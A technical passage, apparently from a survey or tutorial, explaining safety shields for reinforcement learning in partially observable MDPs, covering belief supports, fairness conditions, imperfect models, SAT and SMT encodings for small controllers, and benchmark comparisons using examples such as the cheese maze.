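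Chatterjee and colleagues use such pairs in their proof, for a policy that gives all allowed actions equal probability. Junges and colleagues only sketch a proof, in which the path runs from support to support. Such a path is not enough if a support can contain a hidden trap. In the four-state example with a hidden trap, the agent fails half of the time, even though its only policy is admissible and fair and the supports form a productive region as Junges and colleagues define it. Their definition requires only a path from each support to a goal support.

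Belly and colleagues prove that one direction holds, namely that if some policy almost surely reaches a given set of supports in the POMDP, then some policy also does so in the belief-support MDP.

### Which policies are fair enough

The fairness condition is slightly too weak when the true state stays hidden. For example, an agent starts in one of two rooms, A and B, that look alike, and it doesn't know which. At each step it can push or wait. Pushing in room A takes it to the goal with probability one half. In all other cases, it moves to the other room. Its support is {A, B} until it reaches the goal.

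A policy that alternates between pushing and waiting takes both actions infinitely often, so it is fair. But if the agent starts in room B and pushes first, it will push only in room B and never reach the goal. An agent that tosses a coin at every step will reach the goal almost surely from either room.

A stronger condition solves the problem by requiring the policy to take every allowed action with probability at least ε at every step, for some fixed ε > 0. The bound (1 − q)ᵏ from the correctness proof of the fixed-point algorithm then applies no matter what has happened before, even to policies that have unlimited memory or keep changing during training.

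Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they choose actions at random. One common method takes a random action with some small fixed probability and the best-rated action otherwise. If it picks the random action evenly from those the shield allows, it meets the stronger condition that every allowed action's probability stays above some fixed ε. Other methods sample every action from the output of a neural network, which usually gives all actions positive probability. But training can push some of these probabilities towards zero, and the guarantee requires them to stay above ε.

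After training, a designer may switch exploration off, so the policy always takes the highest-rated action. Suppose this greedy policy goes east in {1} and west in {2}. The shield allows both moves, and under them {1} and {2} form a bottom component without a goal state. Failed moves don't get the agent out, since they only leave it where it is. Training may produce this behaviour, for instance if the agent earns a small reward each time it enters cell 1.

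Chatterjee and colleagues construct a policy that follows a fixed plan for k steps, choosing only allowed actions, and then chooses randomly among the allowed actions. It reaches the goal almost surely for every k, because the first k steps cannot lead out of the winning region and random choices succeed from anywhere inside it. A designer could likewise let a greedy policy choose among the allowed actions for a set number of steps and then switch to random choices.

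### How long the agent may take

The theorem sets no limit on the number of steps. If moves in the cheese maze fail with probability 0.2 and the agent is equally likely to start in cell 6, 7 or 8, the best policy takes 5.4 steps on average to reach cell 10. An agent that chooses uniformly among the allowed actions takes about 43. The shield keeps the agent out of the forbidden cells but does not steer it towards the goal.

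The wait is far longer in POMDPs that Chatterjee and colleagues construct using loops of prime length, like those in the proof about memory. Even the best winning policy in these models needs a double-exponential number of steps on average, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the model.

One of these models has only 13 states, including loops of two, three and five cells that look the same to the agent. The agent enters one of the loops at random. Each step forward sends it back to the start with probability one half. An exit action is fatal everywhere except in the last cell of a loop, where it leads to the goal or back to the start with equal probability. Since the agent does not know which loop it is in, it cannot safely exit until it has seen 30 loop cells in a row. Each attempt succeeds with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, so the agent needs more than a billion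 attempts on average.

Chatterjee and colleagues also show a double-exponential upper bound. If a policy chooses evenly among the allowed actions, the chain contains at most exponentially many pairs, and the expected time to reach the goal is at most exponential in the number of pairs.

Training episodes usually have a step limit, and an agent that would eventually reach the goal may not do so in time. Carr and colleagues stop most of their episodes after 100 steps. They mention that designers can also compute shields for specifications that limit steps or costs. These shields guarantee that the agent reaches the goal within a finite number of steps.

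### Shields from an imperfect model

The designer computes the shield from a partial model, which has the same states, actions and observations as the real environment but may have different transitions. A reach-avoid shield needs a model with exactly the real transitions, but for an avoid shield it is enough that the model overapproximates the environment:

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

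Here P belongs to the environment and P′ to the model. Every transition in the environment must appear in the model, which may also contain others. Carr and colleagues' formal definition is correct, but the sentence introducing their theorem on avoid specifications reverses the condition, requiring every transition in the model to exist in the environment. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, which combines several smaller shields, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reverse the implication in their formula but state it correctly in the next sentence.

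Extra transitions cannot break the avoid guarantee, because they can only make supports larger. The estimator starts with the correct support. At each update, it applies all the real transitions, and perhaps some extra ones, to a set that contains the true state, so the new set also contains it. The shield keeps this set in the winning region, where no support contains a forbidden state.

Transitions that the model wrongly includes can make the shield block safe actions. Suppose the model of the cheese maze wrongly includes a chance of moving from cell 3 to cell 6 when the agent goes south. The estimated support after this move is then {6, 7} instead of {7}, so the shield masks south. The agent is safe, but if it starts in the corridor or in an outer leg, it can never reach cell 10.

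### How extra transitions can lead an agent into a trap

When the agent has a goal to reach, an extra transition can also make the shield too lenient. In the maze with a one-way hole below cell 2, the correct shield masks south in {2} and {2, 3}. Suppose the designer's model includes a ladder from the hole back to cell 2 that the real maze lacks. In the model, every state in the hole's support has a path to cell 10, so the fixed-point algorithm keeps this support. The shield then lets the agent go south from cell 2.

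An agent that knows it is in cell 3 and gives all allowed actions equal probability will now fall into the hole with probability one half. If it starts in cell 2, this probability rises to three quarters. With the correct model, the same agent would reach the goal almost surely. Its policy is fair in both cases, but the path that the proof relies on doesn't exist in the real maze.

The agent has not entered a forbidden state, because the hole is not in AVOID. If the designer had included the hole in AVOID, the shield would have masked the move despite the imaginary ladder.

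### Missing transitions

A missing transition can invalidate both guarantees, because the estimator may then lose track of the true state. Suppose the hole is forbidden and a move in the real maze sometimes carries the agent two cells instead of one, but the model omits these double moves.

An agent in cell 4 goes west until it observes that east, west and south are open. According to the model, it can only be in cell 3, so the estimator reports the support {3} and the shield allows south. But the agent may have slid past cell 3 into cell 2, which gives the same observation, and going south from there drops it into the hole. If the model had included double moves, the support would have been {2, 3}, and the shield would have masked south.

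Some errors of this kind can be detected from the agent's observations. If an agent with support {2} goes east and slides into cell 4, it observes openings only to the east and west. The model has no transition that could produce this observation, so the update rule returns the empty set. A designer can make the agent stop whenever the support is empty. In the slide from cell 4 to cell 2, however, every observation before the fall is consistent with the model, so this check would come too late.

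## Finding small controllers with one SAT query

The exact algorithm lets a policy depend on the whole belief support, but many tasks need much less memory. In their paper on small strategies, Chatterjee and colleagues search directly for a policy with little or no memory. They express the search as one Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, which either finds variable values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Any values it finds describe a winning policy.

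### A policy as a list of allowed actions

There are infinitely many memoryless policies, because a policy can use any probability distribution over actions for each observation. But under any finite-memory policy, whether the agent reaches the goal almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible. For a memoryless policy, these depend only on which actions have positive probability. The search therefore only has to choose a non-empty set of allowed actions for each observation, and the agent can pick uniformly at random from that set.

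In the cheese maze, four observations have two open directions each, so each has three possible sets. The observation with three open directions has seven possible sets, and the one in the bottom row has only one. This makes 3⁴ · 7 = 567 candidates.

A candidate wins if and only if every state the agent can visit has a path to the goal that uses only allowed actions. If one of these states has no such path, the agent reaches that state with positive probability and can never reach the goal from it. If every one of these states has such a path, the agent reaches the goal almost surely, by the same argument as for the exact algorithm. A shortest path never repeats a state, so it has fewer than |S| steps.

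This test follows the true state, so it correctly rejects the only policy in the four-state example with a hidden trap.

### Why the memoryless problem is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here the proposed solution is a set of allowed actions for each observation. One graph search finds the states the agent can visit, and a second, backwards from the goal, finds the states that have a path to it.

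Chatterjee and colleagues show that the problem is also as hard as any other in NP by adapting an earlier proof about games with partial observation, replacing the opponent's moves with random ones. A direct translation from SAT shows why the problem is hard. It starts with a Boolean formula made of clauses such as "x or not y or z". The environment picks a clause at random and asks the agent about the clause's three variables in turn. The agent observes only the variable's name and answers "true" or "false". If an answer satisfies the clause, the agent reaches the goal, and if all three answers fail, it enters a forbidden state.

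A memoryless policy must treat a variable the same way in every clause. If the policy never randomises, its answers form an assignment of truth values, and it wins exactly when this assignment satisfies every clause. Randomising doesn't help, because a random answer can be wrong, so each clause still needs a variable whose answer always satisfies it. Finding a memoryless winning policy is therefore at least as hard as SAT.

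Finding a small controller is NP-complete, whereas the unrestricted problem is EXPTIME-complete. The small-controller problem can therefore be translated into a SAT formula of polynomial size, and SAT solvers handle many large formulas well in practice.

### The variables and constraints

The formula has three groups of variables, which the paper calls A, C and P:

- allow(s, a) is true if the policy may take action a in state s.
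- visit(s) is true if the agent may visit state s.
- path(s, j) is true if the policy allows a path of at most j steps from s to the goal, for j from 0 to a chosen limit k.

The table lists the constraints, including one for forbidden states that Junges and colleagues added later.

| Constraint in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The policy allows some action in every state. | ⋁ₐ allow(s, a) |
| It allows the same actions in states that look alike. | allow(s, a) ↔ allow(t, a), if s and t share an observation |
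| The agent visits every possible starting state. | visit(s), for each starting state s |
| It visits everything that an allowed action can lead to. | visit(s) ∧ allow(s, a) → visit(t), if a can lead from s to t |
| It never visits a forbidden state. | ¬visit(s), for s in AVOID |
| Goal states have a path of any length. | path(s, j), for s in REACH and every j |
| No other state has a path of length zero. | ¬path(s, 0), for s outside REACH |
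| A longer path begins with an allowed action. | path(s, j) ↔ ⋁ₐ (allow(s, a) ∧ ⋁ₜ path(t, j − 1)), for s outside REACH, j ≥ 1, and t ranging over the states a can lead to |
| Every visited state has a path. | visit(s) → path(s, k) |

Junges and colleagues include the constraint ¬path(s, 0), which Chatterjee and colleagues do not list. Without it, the solver could set path(s, 0) to true even where no path exists.

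The original encoding has no forbidden states, but it can represent deadly traps as states that the agent can never leave. A trap has no path to the goal, so the last constraint already prevents the agent from visiting it. The separate constraint for AVOID makes this requirement explicit without changing which policies win.

A solver may also set visit(s) to true for a state the agent cannot reach from the start. This is harmless because the constraints then apply to that state too, so the policy also wins from there.

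The formula has O(|S||A| + |S|k) variables and O(|S|²|A|k) clauses, where |A| is the number of actions. In the variable bound, the first term comes from the pairs of states and actions, and the second from the path variables. Most of the clauses come from the path constraint, which involves every transition once for each value of j. SAT solvers take a list of clauses as input, so a standard translation converts the formula into one, adding auxiliary variables for the nested parts to keep the list from growing too much.

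With k = |S|, the number of variables is quadratic in the number of states and the number of clauses is cubic. Chatterjee and colleagues compare this encoding with a more obvious one that records the state at each position on each path and needs a cubic number of variables and a quartic number of clauses. They suggest starting with a small k and increasing it only if the solver finds no policy.

### The maze from cells 1 and 5

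Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 or cell 5 of the cheese maze, and k = 4. The formula has 44 action variables (one for each pair of the 11 cells and four directions), 11 visit variables and 55 path variables, for a total of 110 before the auxiliary ones. Junges and colleagues index the action variables by observation instead of by state, which reduces their number from 44 to 24 and makes the constraints on states with the same observation unnecessary.

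We can solve this formula by hand:

1. The only way into cell 10 is south from cell 7, so the policy must allow south when it observes openings to the north and south.
2. Cells 6 and 8 give the same observation, and going south from them leads to a forbidden cell. The agent must therefore never visit them.
3. Going south from cell 1 or cell 5 would lead to cell 6 or cell 8, so the agent has to go east from cell 1 and west from cell 5. It therefore visits both cell 2 and cell 4.
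4. Cells 2 and 4 look alike. If the policy allowed only east there, an agent in cell 4 would move back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever. If it allowed only west, the same would happen between cells 1 and 2. The policy must allow both.
5. In cell 3, the policy must allow south, and it may also allow east or west.

The agent therefore has to randomise in cells 2 and 4. It needs six moves on average from cell 1 if moves never fail, it chooses east and west with equal probability in cells 2 and 4, and it always goes south from cells 3 and 7. An agent that remembered where it started would need four. Eight of the 567 candidates win, and they differ only in whether they also allow east or west in cell 3 and north in cell 7.

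With k = 3, the formula would be unsatisfiable even though a policy exists, because the shortest path from cell 1 to cell 10 has four steps.

No memoryless policy wins if the agent starts in cell 6 or cell 8. The policy has to avoid going south there, so it can never go south from cell 7 either, and no value of k helps. This is true even if the agent knows it starts in cell 6, because a memoryless policy cannot use that knowledge after the agent moves.

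### Adding memory

A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory states. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) defines one by two functions. The first chooses an action, possibly at random, from the current memory state and observation. The second chooses the next memory state from the current memory state, the observation and the action.

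Two memory states are enough to win the maze from {6, 7, 8}, and the controller does not need to randomise. It starts in memory state 0.

| Open directions | In memory state 0 | In memory state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| north, south | go north | go south |
| east, south | go east | not needed |
| east, west | go east | go west |
| west, south | go west, switch to 1 | go west |
| east, west, south | go south, switch to 1 | go south |

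An agent that starts in cell 6 goes north and then east until it reaches cell 3, where it switches to memory state 1 and goes south twice. An agent that starts in cell 8 switches when it leaves cell 5, so it goes west through cell 4. One memory state can send the agent west in cell 4 and south in cell 7 because these cells look different. The controller still works if moves can fail, since it repeats the failed move.

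The SAT method can find such controllers if the designer first adds the memory to the model. To search for controllers with m memory states, the designer makes m copies of every state and every observation, one for each memory state. Each action gets m versions, which move the agent in the same way but each lead to a different copy. The agent can observe which copy it is in, so a memoryless policy for the enlarged model is a controller with m memory states for the original. Junges, Jansen and colleagues prove that these policies and controllers correspond exactly.

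This construction multiplies the numbers of states, actions and observations by m. For the maze with two memory states, it gives 22 states and eight actions. The controller in the table needs k = 5, so the formula has 176 action variables, 22 visit variables and 132 path variables, or 330 in total.

Whether this construction is correct depends on how controllers are defined. For example, if the memory update is not allowed to depend on the action, the copies no longer represent the right set of controllers, because an agent in the enlarged model chooses its action and its next memory state together.

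Chatterjee and colleagues instead encode memory directly. They use one group of variables for the actions allowed in each memory state and another for the possible memory updates. They index the visit and path variables by pairs of a state and a memory state. Finding a controller remains NP-complete for any fixed number of memory states, even if that number grows polynomially with the model.

### What an unsatisfiable formula proves

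If the formula is satisfiable, the policy wins, whatever the value of k. If it is unsatisfiable and k is at least |S| · m, no controller with m memory states wins from the chosen start. If k is smaller, there may still be a winning controller that needs longer paths.

Neither result shows that the start is losing, because a controller with more memory may win. One memory state for each belief support is always enough, but the enlarged model would be exponentially large. The loops of prime length show that some models need exponential memory.

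In the direct encoding of Chatterjee and colleagues, controllers choose actions from the memory state alone, and observations affect that choice only by updating the memory. A controller with one memory state therefore has to allow the same actions everywhere, which makes it weaker than a memoryless policy, as Junges, Jansen and colleagues point out.

Suppose the agent in the cheese maze starts in cell 1 or cell 5 and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. A controller of this kind with one memory state would have to allow south everywhere, so the agent could walk from cell 1 down to cell 9. Two memory states are enough. The first allows east and west, the second allows only south, and the agent switches to the second when it observes that it is in cell 3. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable for one memory state and satisfiable for two, even though a memoryless policy wins.

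### How the method performed on benchmarks

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the direct encoding on three families of POMDPs, using the SAT solver Minisat with a 30-minute limit. They compared it with their earlier program, which explores belief supports explicitly.

In the Hallway family, a robot moves forward or turns in a grid with walls and deadly traps, and each action may fail. In Escape, a robot has to evade a randomly moving pursuer that it can see only in adjacent cells. In RockSample, a rover needs two samples of good rocks and is destroyed if it samples a bad one, but it cannot tell which rocks are good until it visits them.

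| Model | States | Memory states | Explicit program | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 11 × 8 | 3,573 | 2 | 128.9 s | 0.6 s |
| Hallway, 29 × 20 | 39,273 | 2 | over 30 min | 1,157.1 s |
| Hallway, 31 × 22 | 47,581 | 2 | over 30 min | over 30 min |
| Escape, 4 × 4 | 259 | 5 | 0.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Escape, 9 × 9 | 6,564 | 5 | 688.6 s | 60.2 s |
| Escape, 12 × 12 | 20,739 | 5 | over 30 min | 505.1 s |
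| RockSample, 4 rocks | 351 | 2 | 0.4 s | 0.06 s |
| RockSample, 9 rocks | 25,173 | 2 | 197.3 s | 79.1 s |

The SAT solver also used less memory, at most 5.6 GB, while the explicit program used about 30 GB before timing out. These comparisons somewhat favour the SAT method, because the times leave out building the formula and the authors chose k and the number of memory states for each family in advance. The explicit program also solves a harder problem, since it considers policies with any amount of memory.

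For Hallway, the formula was unsatisfiable with one memory state and satisfiable with two. This only rules out policies that do not use observations, because the maze from cells 1 and 5 shows the same pattern and has a memoryless winning policy. The result therefore does not establish the conclusion of Chatterjee and colleagues that the Hallway models have no memoryless winning policy.

The unsatisfiable results for Escape also depend on a low path limit. With four memory states, the smallest Escape model would need k = 336 to meet the general condition, but the experiments used k = 8, derived from the diameter of the graph. A limit based on the diameter is not safe in general, because a policy that forbids some actions can make the shortest remaining path much longer.

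### Replacing the path limit with an acyclic graph

Pandey and Rintanen (2018), in *Planning for Partial Observability by SAT and Graph Constraints*, criticise choosing k by trial and error. They note that k = 2 in the satisfiable Escape models is far below the length of the longest paths. The low limit does no harm in those models, since any policy the solver finds is correct. But a designer usually doesn't know in advance which limit will be enough, and a limit that is certain to be enough makes the formula very large.

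Pandey and Rintanen's alternative removes the limit. For each visited state outside the goal, it selects an allowed transition to another state marked as having a path to the goal. This rule alone would allow cell 1 to point to cell 2 and cell 2 back to cell 1, even if neither transition leads to the goal. They therefore require the selected transitions to form a graph without cycles. Because the graph is also finite, following these transitions must eventually lead to the goal.

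The method uses GraphSAT, a SAT solver that can check for cycles while it searches. This makes the formula grow linearly instead of quadratically with the size of the graph of states and transitions. The version with cycle checks was much faster than one using the solver's built-in constraint for reaching one node from another, though the latter would seem the more natural choice.

Pandey and Rintanen compared the two encodings on grid mazes and a pursuit problem, in which the agent must be able to reach its goals again and again. The new encoding was often 100 to 1,000 times faster. For one comb-shaped maze with three memory states, it cut the time from 1,573 seconds to 0.81. The largest formulas became about 1,000 times smaller. The old encoding used the safe path limit in these tests, so it would have done better with a well-chosen k.

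The one exception was a chain of rooms with the goal in the middle. For one model of this type, only the old encoding could prove that two memory states were not enough.

Their plans are also deterministic, so they may need more memory than a randomised policy. In the cheese maze, an agent that starts in cell 1 or cell 5 can win without memory only if it randomises.

Later work improved other parts of the encoding. *Propositional Encodings of Acyclicity and Reachability by using Vertex Elimination* (2021) develops compact formulas for the same graph constraints, especially for graphs with few edges, and cites planning under partial observability as one motivation. In *Planning with Partial Observability by SAT* (2023), Fadnis and Rintanen drop the table from observations to actions and directly require the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. They report much better scaling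 for models with many observations.

A designer can also change what the agent observes. *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2017) searches for extra observations together with a small winning policy. In the cheese maze, a sensor that recognises cell 7 would let a memoryless policy win from cells 6 and 8.

### Controllers for probabilities and rewards

Most later work on finite-state controllers deals with other specifications, such as reaching the goal with probability above 0.9 or in as few steps as possible. The exact probabilities matter for these, so a SAT formula over allowed actions is not enough.

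Junges, Jansen and colleagues treat the probabilities in a controller as unknown parameters. All controllers with m memory states then correspond to a single Markov chain whose transition probabilities are formulas in these parameters. They define a permissive controller as a set of parameter values that all satisfy the specification. They explain how to verify such a set but leave dedicated methods for finding a good candidate to future work. For almost-sure specifications, each solution of the SAT formula already describes such a set, because every choice of positive probabilities for the allowed actions wins.

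*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that searches through deterministic controllers in large groups. To evaluate a group, the program lets the agent choose separately in each true state, as if it could see the state. If even this better-informed agent misses the target, the program discards the group. If the agent makes the same choices in states with the same observation, these choices form a real controller. Otherwise, the program splits the group at an observation where the choices conflict.

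An outer loop adds memory where these conflicts matter most. The paper's example is an eleven-state maze in which moves fail with probability 0.1. Without memory, no deterministic controller reaches the goal almost surely. The program first adds memory for an observation in the corridor and then for the observation that the legs share. The third search finds a controller that needs about 7.17 steps on average, and further memory cannot improve on it.

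In a hallway model, the same approach took less than a second to find a controller without memory that needs 18.5 steps on average. An older method based on integer programming took 900 seconds to find one that needs 22.2. The authors warn that the two values are not exactly comparable. In *Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) combined this search with a method that explores beliefs, so that each could use the controllers found by the other. The combination produced better controllers in less time and with less memory.

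Recent work again uses SAT solvers, now as part of a larger program. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to fix a controller's choices step by step, while a second program calculates the best value that the remaining choices could still achieve. If this value is too low, the solver goes back and tries other choices. The method can also search for a controller that works in several environments or satisfies extra conditions on its structure.

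*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) builds controllers from examples. A planner based on random sampling suggests actions for particular histories, and a learning algorithm generalises these examples into a finite-state controller. The program Storm then checks the controller. If the controller fails the check, the failing runs show where the learning algorithm generalised wrongly.

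One of their tests requires a robot to go right 50 times and then down. Their method found a deterministic controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a program for inductive synthesis, found none within ten minutes. Storm's own method took about a second to find a randomised policy that reaches the target with probability one. PAYNT was faster on several tasks that need only one or two memory states, including two versions of the cheese maze.

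Determining how much memory a controller needs is harder for these specifications. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sufficient number of memory states is undecidable for quantitative goals. For almost-sure goals, the number of belief supports is an upper bound on the number of memory states needed.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy avoids the forbidden states with a probability above a given threshold, some finite-state controller does too. In their proof, the controller imitates the original policy for a limited number of steps and, if the belief enters a winning region during that time, switches to a policy that stays safe forever. The controller may still fail outside the region. With a threshold of 0.99, it may enter a forbidden state in almost one run out of a hundred, so its choices do not provide a shield for an almost-sure specification.

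### Why one controller makes a poor shield

Even a controller that wins almost surely is a poor shield. The two-state controller for the maze, for example, would allow the learner only one action at each step, so the learner would have nothing to learn.

A better option is to collect the supports from which the controller wins and let the learner take every action that leads only to those supports. If a memoryless policy wins from several look-alike states, it wins from any set of them. In the maze with starting cells 1 and 5, the agent can visit cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10. These yield eight of the 14 winning supports. The resulting shield masks south in {1} and {5}, although the agent could safely go down to cell 6 or cell 8 and come back. It also cannot help an agent that starts in one of the legs.

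The choice of start makes a large difference. The two-state controller for {6, 7, 8} wins from all 14 supports if it starts in memory state 0. But in a larger model, the solver may return a controller that follows one narrow route to the goal, because the formula doesn't favor controllers that cover more supports. Junges and colleagues warn that a shield built from such a controller may keep the learner away from important parts of the environment and lower its final performance.

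The algorithm calls the solver repeatedly, each time to find a policy that wins from a belief support not yet in the winning region. Shortcuts to policies found earlier reduce the need for memory, and real-valued ranks replace the path limit k.

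## Growing the region with repeated solver calls

A single solver query finds one policy, and a shield built from it alone may be very restrictive. Junges and colleagues therefore call the solver in a loop. Each call must find a policy that wins from at least one support outside the current region, and the new policy may switch to one found earlier, which they call a shortcut. With shortcuts, simple policies can together produce behaviour that would otherwise need memory.

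### How a shortcut works

Once the solver finds a winning policy σ, the simplest version of the algorithm adds one new action to every state of the POMDP. The action leads directly to a goal state if σ wins from the current state, and to a forbidden state otherwise. Taking the action represents following σ from then on, so an agent can take it safely only if σ wins from every state in its support.

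Junges and colleagues show that this change does not affect the maximal winning region. An extra action cannot make a winning support losing, and it cannot make a losing support winning because wherever a winning policy takes the shortcut, an agent in the original POMDP could follow σ instead.

The shortcut reduces how much memory a policy needs. A plan with two phases normally requires the agent to remember which phase it is in. If the solver has already found a winning policy from the start of the second phase, the new policy only has to get the agent there.

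### The cheese maze in two answers

At the start, the region contains only {10}, the goal cell. The program uses the solver to find a memoryless policy that wins from at least one support outside the region. One possible result is the memoryless policy for an agent that starts in cell 1 or cell 5. This policy wins from cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10.

The program groups these cells by observation and stores {1}, {2, 4}, {3}, {5}, {7} and {10}, which represent eight winning supports.

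The region does not yet contain {6, 8}, because a memoryless policy cannot go north in cells 6 and 8 but south in cell 7. The shortcut removes this conflict. In the second answer, the policy goes north whenever it observes openings to the north and south, and takes the shortcut at the junction (cell 1, 3 or 5). The agent then follows the first policy, which goes south from cell 7.

Going north is also safe in cell 7, so the second policy wins from {6, 7, 8}. Of this set's seven non-empty subsets, only {7} was already in the region. Adding the other six increases the region from eight supports to 14, which is the maximal winning region. A third call finds nothing new, so the loop stops.

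The solver could also have grown the region in smaller steps, first returning a policy that goes south from cell 7, which adds only {7}, and then one that goes south from cell 3. The loop would have needed more calls but ended with the same 14 supports. In general, the order in which the solver returns policies doesn't affect the final region, because a policy that works with the shortcuts of a small region still works when the region is larger.

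### Ranks instead of a path limit

The SAT encoding of a memoryless policy needs a path limit k and a variable for each state and path length up to k. Junges and colleagues replace the path variables of each state s with one real number, rank(s). Every visited state outside the goal must have an allowed action that can lead to a state with a lower rank.

Ranks fall at every step of such a path, so the path cannot visit a state twice. Since there are only finitely many states, the path has to end. It can end only at the goal, because every other visited state has a next state with a lower rank. For the first policy in the maze, the solver could give cell 10 rank 0, cell 7 rank 1, cell 3 rank 2, cells 2 and 4 rank 3, and cells 1 and 5 rank 4, though only the order of these numbers matters.

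For a POMDP with 1,000 states, the safe choice k = 1,000 requires about a million path variables, while the new encoding needs 1,000 ranks regardless of path length. Pandey and Rintanen's acyclic graphs serve the same purpose but rely on a SAT solver with a special check for cycles.

A plain SAT solver cannot compare real numbers, so the problem now requires an SMT solver. The comparisons belong to difference logic, a restricted form of arithmetic in which each condition compares the difference between two variables with a constant.

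### Letting the solver choose the shortcuts

Adding a real action for every policy would make the POMDP larger after each answer. Junges and colleagues leave the POMDP unchanged and represent shortcuts inside the formula. They keep the variables allow and visit from the SAT encoding, with allow now indexed by observation, and add the following ones:

- rank(s) is the real number that replaces the path variables of state s.
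- switch(z) is true if the policy takes one more action after observation z and then hands over to an earlier policy.
- handover(s) is true if the environment may be in state s at the moment of the handover.
- shortcut(z) is the number of the stored set that the agent relies on if it observes z at the handover.
- new(z) is true if the visited states with observation z form a support outside the region.

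The table lists the constraints. In each row, z is the observation of state s, and t is a state that action a can lead to from s.

| Constraint in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The policy allows some action for every observation. | ⋁ₐ allow(z, a) |
| The agent never enters a forbidden state. | ¬visit(s) ∧ ¬handover(s), for s in AVOID |
| Without a switch, the policy visits every state that an allowed action can lead to. | visit(s) ∧ allow(z, a) ∧ ¬switch(z) → visit(t) |
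| With a switch, the handover can happen in any of these states. | visit(s) ∧ allow(z, a) ∧ switch(z) → handover(t) |
| At a handover, the policy relies on one of the n sets stored for the observation. | handover(s) → 1 ≤ shortcut(z) ≤ n |
| That set contains the current state. | handover(s) → shortcut(z) ≠ i, if s is not in the i-th set |
| Every visited state has a path to the goal or to a handover. | visit(s) → switch(z) ∨ ⋁ₐ (allow(z, a) ∧ ⋁ₜ rank(t) < rank(s)), for s outside REACH |
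| A support is new if no stored set contains it. | new(z) ↔ for every set X stored for z, visit(s) holds for some s outside X |
| The answer contains at least one new support. | new(z) holds for some z |

If the region has no set for some observation yet, visiting any state with that observation counts as new. No constraint specifies a starting support, so the solver can begin wherever a policy is easiest to find. It adds the harder parts of the region later, when more shortcuts are available.

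For the cheese maze, the formula has 75 variables: 24 for actions, 11 each for visits, ranks and handovers, and six each for switches, shortcuts and new supports.

### One shortcut for each observation

The variable shortcut(z) has a single value for each observation because the agent cannot choose a shortcut based on the true state. In the tiger problem, for example, the region after two answers contains a separate support for each position of the tiger. If the solver could pick a shortcut for each state, it would wrongly count the union of the two supports as winning. With one shortcut per observation, the constraints rule this out because neither support contains both states.

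### Switching after one action

A shortcut that works like an ordinary action has a drawback. Suppose cell A is directly west of cell B, the two look alike, and moves never fail. Going south from A leads into a forbidden pit, while going south from B leads to the goal. An agent that knows it is in A can win by going east and then south.

The solver can first find the policy "go south" for {B}. To win from {A}, the agent should go east and then take the shortcut in B. But a memoryless policy has to allow the same actions in both cells, and taking the shortcut in A would be fatal. The designer would have to add a memory state just so the agent could tell whether to move east or take the shortcut. According to Junges and colleagues, many models need the extra memory.

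The variable switch(z) encodes this small piece of memory in the formula. The policy for {A} goes east with switch set to true and hands over one step later, in B. The final algorithm lets the policy take a shortcut either immediately or after the next action.

The right moment to switch policies can depend on whether moves ever fail. If they can fail in the cheese maze, an agent that tries to go north from cell 6 may stay there. No stored set contains cell 6 yet, so the policy cannot switch after this move. It can instead keep going north until it reaches a junction, make one more move there, and then switch. Even if that last move fails, the agent is in a cell that the first policy covers.

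### Storing only the largest supports

The program stores the largest winning supports it has found as bit strings, in a separate list for each observation. When it adds {6, 7, 8} in the maze, it can drop {7}, which is a subset. A set of 100 states with the same observation takes 100 bits and represents about 1.3 × 10³⁰ supports, so one solver answer can greatly enlarge the region.

The lists can be long. If the winning supports among 20 look-alike states are exactly those with at most ten members, the program needs 184,756 entries.

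The bit strings also make it easy to state the requirement that a new policy cover a new set. If the list for an observation contains {6, 7} and {7, 8}, the policy has to cover a set that includes cell 8, which is missing from the first set, and cell 6, which is missing from the second, such as {6, 8}.

The program doesn't have to store the policies themselves, because a shield needs only the region.

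### Making the solver calls count

The solver stops as soon as it finds values that satisfy the formula, so an answer may cover fewer states than its policy could. In the maze, the second answer might mark only cells 6 and 8 as visited, even though going north also wins from cell 7. If the program stored {6, 8} right away, it would need another call to find {6, 7, 8}.

The program therefore extends each policy before storing it. The program first fixes the actions that the policy allows for the observations where it covers something new. It then calls the solver repeatedly to find more states and actions compatible with these choices, until the solver finds no more. In the example, the extension adds cell 7.

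The program also saves time by reusing earlier work, since most of the formula stays the same from one call to the next. Modern SMT solvers can keep constraints in layers on a stack. The bottom layer describes the POMDP, which never changes, the middle layer describes the stored sets, and the top layer requires a new support. After each answer, the program removes the top layer, adds constraints for the new sets and puts a stricter requirement on top. Old constraints pile up, so it occasionally rebuilds the whole formula.

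### Finding easy cases without the solver

A graph search is enough to find some parts of the region. The program runs this search before the first solver call and again after each extension of the region.

The program first treats the POMDP as if the agent could see the true state. If even this agent cannot avoid a positive risk of entering AVOID from some state, no policy can win from there, so the program treats the state as a dead end. If the agent reaches the goal almost surely from a state whatever it does, the program can count that state as a goal.

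The program then looks for fully winning observations, meaning that the agent can win from the set of all states with that observation. It adds an observation if a single action leads from each of its states only to goal states or to observations already known to be fully winning. Since each new observation may make others easier to find, the program alternates between the two kinds of search until neither finds anything new.

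In the cheese maze, this search finds nothing at first. After the first solver answer, the observations in cells 1 to 5 all win as a whole. If moves never fail, going north from cells 6, 7 and 8 leads only to cells 1, 3 and 5, so the search adds {6, 7, 8} without needing a second solver answer. If moves can fail, going north may leave the agent in cell 6, 7 or 8, so the program still needs the solver.

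An observation that wins as a whole is also convenient at run time, because an agent that receives it knows that its support is in the region, whatever happened before.

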